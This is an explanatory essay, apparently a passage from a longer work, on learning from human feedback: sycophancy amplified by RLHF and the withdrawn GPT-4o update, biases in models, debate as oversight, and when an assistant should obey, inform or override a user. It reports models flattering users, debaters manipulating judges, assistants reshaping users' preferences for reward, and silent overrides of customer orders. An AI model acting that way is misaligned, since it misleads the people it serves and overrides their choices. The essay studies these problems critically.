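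### Correcting quick judgements with slow ones

Careful judgements take too long to collect for every answer, but developers can use a few of them to correct many quick ones. Suppose physicians make 10,000 quick choices between a draft that repeats the diagnosis on a patient's chart and one that suggests something else, and they choose the repeated diagnosis 80% of the time. The developers pick 200 of these cases at random and ask the physicians to reconsider them, with an hour for each case and a colleague to consult.

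| Quick choice | Cases | Same choice after careful thought | Changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the diagnosis | 160 | 72 (45%) | 88 (55%) |
| Suggest something else | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 (10%) |

If the same pattern holds for all 10,000, the share who would repeat the diagnosis after careful thought is:

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.38

In the standard choice model with β = 1, repeating the diagnosis led by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. It now trails by 0.49.

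But the quick choices make this estimate only slightly more precise. The 95% margin of error is about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 if the developers used the 200 careful judgements alone. If only 5% of the physicians in each row had changed their minds, the quick choices would have cut the margin roughly in half, from 5.8 points to about 3. So quick feedback saves the most effort when it already predicts careful judgement well.

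Applying one average correction to every case could also do harm, because the diagnosis on the chart is often right. The developers would need separate corrections for different kinds of patient, such as those who haven't responded to asthma treatment, and enough careful judgements to estimate each one. The method also can't correct a mistake that people still make after thinking for an hour.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar way to save money, which is to train an AI judge to approximate expensive human oversight. They want the judge to flag cases for further guidance when its confidence is low. This requires its confidence to match how often it agrees with the most reliable judgements available. A judge trained only on quick choices could be very confident about the cases in which physicians anchor.

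### Helping raters to judge

Extra time doesn't help much if a rater doesn't know what to look for. Shah and colleagues note that tired or unmotivated raters may default to favoring longer answers, and they list focusing too much on the short term as another likely bias. They suggest using AI systems to help raters. Even an expert lawyer would take a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly check a few lines where an AI critic had pointed out a flaw. In one experiment they cite, raters with AI-written critiques caught more bugs in code than raters without them.

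A critique can also be wrong. In *debate*, two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's answers, and a person decides which answer is right. This works only if lies are easier to expose than to defend. The results that Shah and colleagues review are mixed. Debate has helped judges in some experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In another set of experiments, with language models as judges, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly when the judge and debaters had the same information.

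Debate doesn't remove the judge's own biases either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. When one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers gave this rhetoric to the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others, so the shift was a response to style, not the truth. They used only manipulated debates that had changed at least one language model's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

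Raters may also defer to the AI without thinking. Shah and colleagues warn that this is more likely if the AI gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends, as an ideal, a judge who has no prior view and doesn't know which answer the AI favours. Developers could meet both conditions with a physician who hasn't seen the chart, but the anchored physician already has a view.

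### When thinking creates the preference

These methods work best when the question has a correct answer, such as the patient's diagnosis or the television's resolution. But the person choosing between two jobs may not have a preference until they think about the choice, and how they think about it may determine what they prefer.

Suppose developers ask two similar groups of people to consider the same job offer for an hour. One group first lists what they would miss about their current job, and the other first lists what they might gain from the new one. Afterwards, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose to stay, and nobody has changed their answer a month later. Staying leads by 0.85 points if the developers correct their quick feedback to match the first group, but leaving leads by 0.41 if they match it to the second. They could assign people to the two lists at random and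 get an average of 55% for staying, but a third list might have given a different average.

Asking people for their reasons can have a similar effect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised features that only the rejected answer had. Unfamiliar texts are easy to mix up, so this doesn't prove that they had no preference at first. But Wu also cites an experiment in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. Asking for reasons may therefore change the preference a developer is trying to uncover.

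Asking people in hindsight doesn't settle the matter either, because their choice can change what they value. Someone who takes the riskier job may come to care more about independence, and someone who stays may come to care more about security. Each could sincerely approve of the advice they followed, so even if developers could simulate both futures perfectly, the two versions of the person could still disagree about which advice was better.

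## How assistants trained on approval affect the people they advise

The physician who anchored on asthma grades the advice they receive from the assistant, so their approval can reward *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes an assistant more sycophantic. They consider questions that reveal a false belief. For example, someone asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. Each possible answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. Since training multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(r/λ), before rescaling, the change in the chance of agreement is:

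p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / (pM_agree + (1 − p)M_correct)

Here p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, M_agree is the average of exp(r/λ) over its agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections. Training makes agreement more common exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If training is mild (λ is large), this happens when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

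Under stronger training, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are especially charming, score 3. Corrections score higher on average, at 1 against 0.15. If the starting model agrees half the time, mild training with λ = 1 reduces this to 42%. But stronger training with λ = 0.25 favors the charming answers so heavily that the assistant agrees 99.3% of the time. A developer who tested only the mild version would think that training reduces sycophancy.

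Shapira and colleagues note that when the starting model is confident enough to ignore the user's belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to amplify. The Linda calculation showed that this protects users only when training is mild.

The reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections comes from the raters, but corrections can get the higher average reward even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. In the standard choice model, the gap depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so grovelling it wins only 1%. Raters then prefer agreement 54% of the time, but the tenth answer's heavy losses pull the average log-odds down to −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

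Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when users rate the answers to their own questions. Suppose 80% of people with a misconception prefer the answer that agrees with it, compared with 30% of people without it. If users with the misconception rate their own conversations, they prefer agreement 80% of the time. If separate raters do it and 30% of them share the misconception, they prefer agreement 45% of the time, so correction gets the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture.

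### How often rewards favour a misconception

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the assistant's earlier answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the mistake. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers supporting the user had the higher average score.

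These reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, but on a large minority they would push an assistant towards error. The researchers tested this prediction by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one that scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the rest. These results matched the prediction and are good evidence for the mechanism, particularly because the researchers had measured the reward gap on answers from a different model. The 30–40% figure is less certain as an estimate for ordinary use, since few assistants receive instructions never to correct a user.

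They also derive the smallest change to training that would stop sycophancy from increasing, which is to subtract λ ln(M_agree/M_correct) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever that number is positive. In the example with the charming answers and λ = 0.25, a penalty of 1.25 points returns the rate of agreement to 50%. The penalty can't improve on the starting model, and it applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so the developers need a way to recognise these prompts.

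### What agreement does to people

Advice about personal conflicts seldom has an answer that anyone can look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore measured how often assistants endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts:

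- **General advice.** On 3,027 questions, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- **Conflicts.** On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.
- **Harmful actions.** On 6,560 statements describing acts such as lying or forging a signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

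The headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rate was zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned, which makes the gap on that set as large as possible. The percentages for general advice and harmful actions also exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Only about 885 of a typical model's answers to the 3,027 advice questions were counted.

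The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after the affirming response, on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

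| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
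| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

People preferred the affirming response, which made them less willing to repair the relationship, so a developer who trained a model on these ratings would get more affirming responses. The effects were smaller in the real conflicts but still clear. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling people that a person had written the reply significantly changed how much it swayed them, although they trusted it more when they believed a person had written it. In a further analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving response, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

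One possible reason is that affirming responses mentioned the other person's point of view less often. People also described these responses as "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected. Someone who consults a chatbot to check their own judgement may therefore mistake a repetition of their view for an independent opinion.

The experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from the flattery. They had no neutral response, because people tended to read neutral responses as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The community's verdict is a reason to think that more doubt was an improvement in the imagined conflicts, but there was no such verdict for the real ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's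 intentions after a single conversation, so "dependence" in the title refers to a wish to ask again rather than a habit.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

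The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

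Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total 0.2 points towards flattery. If λ = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the trained model flatters the user less than 1% of the time with none of the changes, 5% with any one, 27% with any two and 73% with all three. A developer who tested each change separately would see only the 5% rate and have little reason for concern.

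OpenAI's checks before release failed in the same way that held-out feedback fails. In a small trial, the new model did well on ratings and other measures of what users liked, but these measures reflected the same preference for agreeable answers that had helped cause the problem. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

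This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The company published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and let such problems block a launch even if users' ratings were good.

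### Whether feedback causes the other biases

Raters reward agreement, so training on their judgements produces it. Language models also have biases that raters may not have rewarded. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. The first of its four studies used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger *omission bias* than the people did. This bias is a tendency to prefer inaction even when acting would lead to a better result.

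The models also tended to answer "no", whichever way the researchers worded the question. A chatbot with this bias leans towards advising a person to stay if they ask "Should I leave my job?" and to leave if they ask "Should I stay in my job?" People in the study didn't have this bias, so the models can't have acquired it just by copying a typical rater. Developers may have caused it by training models to be cautious, but that is a guess.

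Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of the same model, Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version trained to be a chatbot had both biases. The version trained only to predict text had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The researchers call this "some evidence" that chatbot training is responsible. This evidence comes from one family of models, and such measurements can be fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers could change when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

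Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They used two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example instructions and answers, one originally used for each model. They trained each model on each set three times and measured 32 biases. Models with the same *pretraining*, the initial training to predict text, had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the biases came from the examples.

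The difference was modest. The researchers used a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10, and grouping them by examples scored 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

Their scores for the original models help reconcile the two studies. The table covers the *certainty effect*, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A positive score means a human-like bias, a negative score means the opposite bias, and zero means no consistent bias.

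| Bias | OLMo, pretrained only | OLMo, after fine-tuning | T5, pretrained only | T5, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the biases were close to zero before fine-tuning and much larger afterwards, which fits what Cheung and colleagues saw in Llama. But on the two tests where the models moved in opposite directions, most models kept their direction when the researchers swapped the examples. Fine-tuning seems to bring out a bias whose direction depends largely on the pretrained model. So both studies can be right, and a developer who tests only the pretrained model may miss a bias that appears after fine-tuning.

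Neither study isolates the effect of human approval. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on example answers and used no reward model. Their two main models differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text, so effects attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences. Still, if some biases depend on what a model learned before it received any feedback, correcting the feedback won't necessarily remove them.

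### Biased questions

Most tests of these biases give a model one isolated question, but people usually consult a chatbot in a conversation, where they may reveal their own biases. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight models the same decisions with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed one of nine biases. Language models wrote the messages, and other language models checked that they sounded natural and showed the intended bias. The table shows the average strength of bias for four of the eight models, where 0 means no bias.

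| Model | No earlier message | After a neutral message | After a biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Compared with no message, biased messages increased the average bias in six of the eight models, but neutral messages increased it in seven, and usually by more. For most models, then, being in a conversation had a larger effect than what the user said. Obvious bias in a message may even have led some models to correct for it.

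The models also didn't specifically adopt the bias the user showed. A message that showed loss aversion, for example, was no more likely to increase the model's loss aversion than to increase some other bias. This makes the effect different from sycophancy, in which an assistant adopts the user's view. However, the scores don't measure the direction of a bias, so a model that overcorrected would also count as biased. In practice, the finding matters mainly for testing, because a chatbot that does well on isolated questions may do worse in conversation.

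### Biases that the wording creates

An assistant can also mislead its reader with accurate information, for example through framing, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in medicine. They gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer.

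The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases a participant switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. For example, one participant correctly answered a question about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well, then changed their answer after reading an analysis that emphasized that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

The researchers link such changes to anchoring, loss aversion and, most often, *authority bias*, meaning too much deference to a source that seems expert. Authority bias is a questionable label here because most of the larger models were right more than 80% of the time, so participants who were right less than half the time had good reason to defer to them. Participants also explained their changes after seeing the correct answers, so hindsight could have affected what they remembered. Some of the harm came from plain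 errors in the analyses. People who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong, and 5.6% of the time when it was right.

To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng, Chan and colleagues gave every model the same list of medical facts to write up. A language model then read each version twice, once instructed to reason carefully and once instructed to imitate human biases. The careful reading was more accurate than the biased one by less than one percentage point for the five larger models and by 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. But the careful reading was also less accurate on the smaller models' versions than on the larger models', so the smaller models' versions had evidently lost or obscured some of the facts, and wording wasn't the only difference. No human read these versions, so the effect of wording alone on clinicians remains unknown.

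The researchers also compared models at different stages of training and found no consistent effect of learning from preferences. When each model wrote its own analysis, the careful reader's lead fell from 7.7 points after training on example answers to 0.8 after DPO for one Llama model, but rose from 3.9 to 5.5 for one OLMo model. If preference training generally taught models to exploit their readers' biases, the lead should have grown more consistently.

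### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were tested in the medical study. They changed correct answers to wrong ones in 2.4%, 0% and 1.2% of cases respectively, compared with 6.6% for the worst of the small models. Developers have since released stronger models, and the often-quoted figures on sycophancy come from models older than these three.

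Larger models seem to make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that psychologists study. Across the 45 models that Knipper and colleagues tested, greater size reduced biased answers by up to 39.5%, and more detailed prompts reduced them by up to 14.9%. The trend has exceptions. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had three models decide how much stock to order when demand was uncertain. People typically order too little of a product with a high profit margin and too much of one with a low margin. GPT-4, the most sophisticated of the three models, made the same errors, and its orders were up to 70% further from the best order than people's.

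Sycophancy is less likely than arithmetic errors to disappear as models improve, because training will still push a more capable model to agree with users if its reward favours agreement. GPT-4o came close to the best possible decisions in the stock-ordering experiment, yet OpenAI had to withdraw an update to the same model for flattering users.

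## Whether an assistant should correct, inform or defer

After the stock market falls by 20%, a customer tells a financial assistant to sell their entire share fund. The assistant can place the order itself, and its developers have trained it to look for *panic selling*, in which frightened savers sell after a fall and then miss any recovery. This customer may be panicking about money they won't need for 25 years, or they may need the money next month for the deposit on a flat they have agreed to buy. The instruction is the same either way, and the assistant could respond in four ways.

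| Policy | What the assistant does | Customer who is panicking | Customer who needs the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | Sells the fund | Misses any recovery | Gets the money |
| Silently act on an inferred preference | Keeps most of the fund and doesn't mention it | Stays invested | Can't pay for the flat |
| Point out the suspected error | Explains panic selling, then sells if the customer confirms | May reconsider | Confirms and gets the money |
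| Ask a further question | Asks when the customer will need the money | Answers "in 25 years" and may reconsider | Answers "next month" and gets the money |

The second policy is the most *paternalistic*, meaning that it interferes with someone's choice for their own good. Even an assistant that only gives advice could follow this policy by leaving selling out of its list of options. Reweighting biased feedback can have a similar effect, because users see the resulting advice but not the judgements the developers discounted.

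### When overriding a choice pays

Let p be the probability that a choice is mistaken, given everything the assistant knows. Let C_m be the cost of letting a mistake stand, and C_o the cost of overriding a sound choice. Overriding has the lower expected cost only if:

pC_m > (1 − p)C_o, or equivalently p > C_o/(C_m + C_o)

If a wrongful override is as bad as an uncorrected mistake, the assistant should override only choices that are more likely to be mistaken than sound. If a wrongful override is three times as bad, the probability that the choice is mistaken has to be above 75%. If an uncorrected mistake is nine times as bad as a wrongful override, the probability only has to be above 10%. An emergency doctor's threshold for treating a possible heart attack comes from the same calculation.

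The rule assumes that the assistant knows what to do instead. This is easy when the only options are to sell or keep a fund. But a worker who saves the wrong amount may be saving too little or too much, so an assistant that correctly detects a mistake could still make it worse.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 choices are mistaken, and a bias detector correctly classifies 82% of the mistaken choices and 82% of the sound ones.

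| Choices | Flagged as mistaken | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mistaken | 164 | 36 |
| 800 sound | 144 | 656 |

About 47% of the flagged choices (144 out of 308) are sound. The share is high because there are four times as many sound choices as mistaken ones. If only 5% of all choices were mistaken, about 81% of the flagged ones would be sound. These figures assume that the detector is right 82% of the time, a rate taken from the judge that Horter and colleagues used, which picked the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. Assessing a single choice is a different task, so a real detector could do better or worse.

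If every uncorrected mistake and every wrongful override costs $1,000, overriding all the flagged choices prevents $164,000 of harm and causes $144,000, a net gain of $20,000. Asking each customer a question instead might take $10 worth of their time, or about $3,000 in total. If only 30% of the mistaken customers change their minds in response, and 10% of the others abandon a sound choice, the net gain is still about $32,000.

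Overriding does better than asking when mistakes are very costly and conversation seldom changes minds. If each mistake costs $10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, overriding gains about $1.5 million, compared with about $475,000 for asking.

### Reasons to defer

The customer knows about the flat, and the assistant doesn't. Ludwig and colleagues are optimistic about algorithmic advice, but they note that people with private information may sometimes beat an algorithm that is generally more accurate. In their example, a mother choosing a school for her child has several aims, may not fully understand them, and may leave important ones unsaid. An assistant that overrides her loses this information, but it may learn some of it by asking.

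Acting silently can do harm even when the assistant has guessed correctly. Ludwig and colleagues point out that workers who don't realise their employer has enrolled them in a pension plan will have less money at the end of the month, and may borrow to make up the difference. A customer who doesn't know about an override also can't complain about it, so the developers may never find out it was wrong.

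People may also have a right to make their own mistakes. In that case, overriding someone has a cost, a, whether or not their choice was sound, and the rule becomes:

pC_m > (1 − p)C_o + a

In the illustration with equal costs, overriding a flagged choice gains $65 on average. If customers value control over their savings at more than $65 per flagged choice, the assistant should leave their choices alone.

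People's right to be wrong is much weaker when they are deciding for someone else. The physician who anchored on asthma has no right to misjudge the patient's heart, so an assistant has good reason to press its objection. But the physician has examined the patient and may know something that isn't on the chart, so the assistant also has reason not to change the diagnosis silently.

### Reasons to correct

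Deferring to people's behaviour can leave them with harm that they would regret and never chose to risk. Ludwig and colleagues describe an analysis of New York City data that found that 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place of the hearing easy to find, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. The threat of an arrest warrant makes sense for people who stay away on purpose, but some people evidently hadn't understood the form. An assistant that took their absence as a preference would have misread them. Clearer information was enough to help these people, so there was no need to overrule them.

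Giving people information doesn't always change what they do. US regulations made credit card companies tell customers how much to pay each month to clear their balance in three years, and this barely changed what people paid. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that companies may have hidden the figure on monthly statements instead of showing it to people as they paid. A panicking customer could also dismiss an assistant's warning as something it tells everyone.

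An assistant has a stronger case for refusing an instruction that would harm other people. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives several examples of robots that don't comply. A nurse robot attends to a patient in distress instead of fetching water, a taxi robot won't break the law even when nobody is watching, and another robot refuses a request because the person is an alcoholic. Only the last is clearly paternalistic. The paper assumes that the user can override a machine's objection. That would turn the refusal to the alcoholic into a warning, which respects their choice, but it would poorly protect the patient in distress.

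### Obedience when the model of the person is wrong

An assistant that departs from instructions relies on its own model of what the person wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined what happens when that model is wrong in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, which uses "robot" for any autonomous system. In their setup, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order by chance. The robot sees each order and either follows it or does something else. It has to learn from the orders how much the person cares about each feature of the options, such as speed or cost.

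The ideal robot takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the history of orders, h. The latest order, o, is one of the available actions, so:

max over a of E[R(a) | h] ≥ E[R(o) | h]

If its model is correct, this robot therefore never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that it does better unless the person always gives the best order. In the long run, it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available. Less reliable people eventually gain more from the robot, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

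The guarantee fails if the assistant's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the customer values growth and ready cash equally. Keeping the fund scores 3 for growth and 0 for cash, and selling it scores 0 for growth and 4 for cash, so selling is better by one point. If the model includes only growth, and earlier orders suggest that the customer likes growth, the assistant will treat the order to sell as a mistake and keep the fund. If the model also includes cash, the assistant can take the order as evidence that cash matters to the customer.

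Adding features that the person doesn't care about is much less harmful than leaving out features that matter to them. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot with extra features obeyed more often than it should have, because it had more ways to explain an order as sensible, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than the one that always obeyed.

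Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. They use a simpler robot that acts on whichever priorities best fit the orders so far. After a single order, this robot should almost always be able to find priorities that make that order the best choice. So it obeys for a trial period and checks each order separately. If it often can't find priorities that justify an order, its list of features is probably too short, and it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

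The check is less useful against bias. Milli and colleagues assume that people's errors are random, though they acknowledge that real people's errors aren't. A customer who panics after every fall gives the same orders as someone who prefers to hold cash in a falling market. The assistant would infer that preference, pass its own check, and learn to help the customer sell in a panic. The check therefore can't identify customers who are making a mistake, though it still protects sensible customers from an assistant that misunderstands what they want. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to judge when to follow orders, but think they should err on the side of obedience for now.

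### Instructions and intentions

In an earlier study from 2026, *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?*, Horter and colleagues found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to act on the intent behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. This supports departing from someone's words to serve their aim, but gives much less support to replacing that aim.

In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, Horter describes a project on the same question. When the system suspects that a person has made an error, a language model suggests what they most likely meant, and a robot can check with them before acting. If someone asks for a tomato and there are none in the house, the robot could offer a similar ingredient. If they ask it to put dishes in the dishwasher and some would be damaged, it could ask whether they are sure. The person would probably recognise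 either problem as soon as the robot mentioned it, so a quick question resolves the problem. The customer selling their fund, however, may hear the same sort of question and disagree that there is a problem.

This difference also affects how researchers can test such a system. *Distill* (2026) describes a tool that helps people refine a first request to a hospital robot. In one version of the study, the researchers gave participants the goal that a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file, then observed whether the tool guided them to it. In the other, participants chose their own goals. Researchers can count how often a question leads to the right answer if they assigned the goal, but otherwise they have to rely on what participants say they meant. Someone unsure whether to sell a fund may not have a settled goal for the questions to uncover.

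### An adviser who asks first

Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to act as "thought partners" that help people reach the choice they would make after careful thought. They model this on the savings programme Save More Tomorrow, in which an adviser combined questions with advice. In its first trial, 286 of the 315 employees approached wanted to talk to the adviser. His software usually recommended saving the most the plan allowed, but he had noticed that the average worker who received this advice "shuts down and does nothing". So before getting the software's recommendation, he asked employees how much they were willing to save, and most said they could barely make ends meet.

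The conversations led workers to different choices, including no increase for some, whereas switching them to a higher rate without telling them would have treated them all alike. The workers' decisions were real, but they don't show that software would have had the same effect as a person talking with them face to face.

The evidence for software is more mixed. When Ludwig and colleagues described the undetectable plane to GPT-4o, it advised them to ignore the money already spent. They also had a language model rewrite two confusing credit card offers, which made the late fees easier to find. These examples show what a model can write, but nobody measured whether people made better decisions after reading the advice or the rewritten offers.

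In bail decisions, judges choose whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm can predict who would skip court or be arrested again. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that better predictions could reduce crime by up to 25% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by over 40% without increasing crime. They simulated release decisions rather than studying courts where judges used the predictions, and real judges might ignore good predictions or follow bad ones.

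A prediction also doesn't settle what to do about the risk. Two judges could agree that a defendant has a 20% risk of skipping court but disagree about whether that justifies jail. A decision aid that tells judges the risk can correct a false belief and still leave this judgement to them. But a judge's mistakes harm the defendant and the public, so having left the decision to the judge is a weaker defence of a bad outcome than having left a choice to a customer.

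Algorithms can also train people to make fewer mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, in which a training programme included practice on a computer simulator that gave feedback on their decisions. The training reduced officers' use of non-lethal force on real patrols by 23%. A decision aid that trains people lets them keep making their own choices, but training takes too long to help someone who wants to sell a fund this afternoon.

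### How informing people can steer them

An assistant that informs people also influences them. The customer may keep the fund after reading about savers who sold too early, but sell it after reading about savers who waited too long, even if both accounts are accurate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) argues that an assistant may also change what people want over time.

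Deferring to the person doesn't avoid this problem, because their preferences at different times can conflict. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to forget that and order fast food, the assistant has to decide which instruction to follow.

In another example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea and would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. By the third, his total satisfaction is positive, so an assistant that maximises his satisfaction over a long enough period will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such an assistant and find a problem with each. The table gives five of these objectives.

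| Whose judgement the assistant tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to change the person |
| The person's at the end | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | They may be unable to change their mind later |
| A version of the person that the developers consider correct | The developers have to choose that version |
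| Every possible version of the person | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second row, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They put correcting for cognitive biases in the fourth row. They don't object to it if the developers choose well, but that choice can't be made from the mathematics alone. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers could stay the same while the influence looked welcome.

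The last row is the most cautious. If θ stands for one possible version of the person, a policy π is acceptable only if:

expected reward of π judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing judged by θ, for every θ

This rules out converting Bob, since his original self objects. It can also rule out helping someone. Carroll and colleagues count a person's beliefs as part of θ, so a customer who wrongly believes that the market will fall to zero can veto any policy that leads them to keep the fund. A developer who follows the rule strictly may be unable to correct even a plain factual error.

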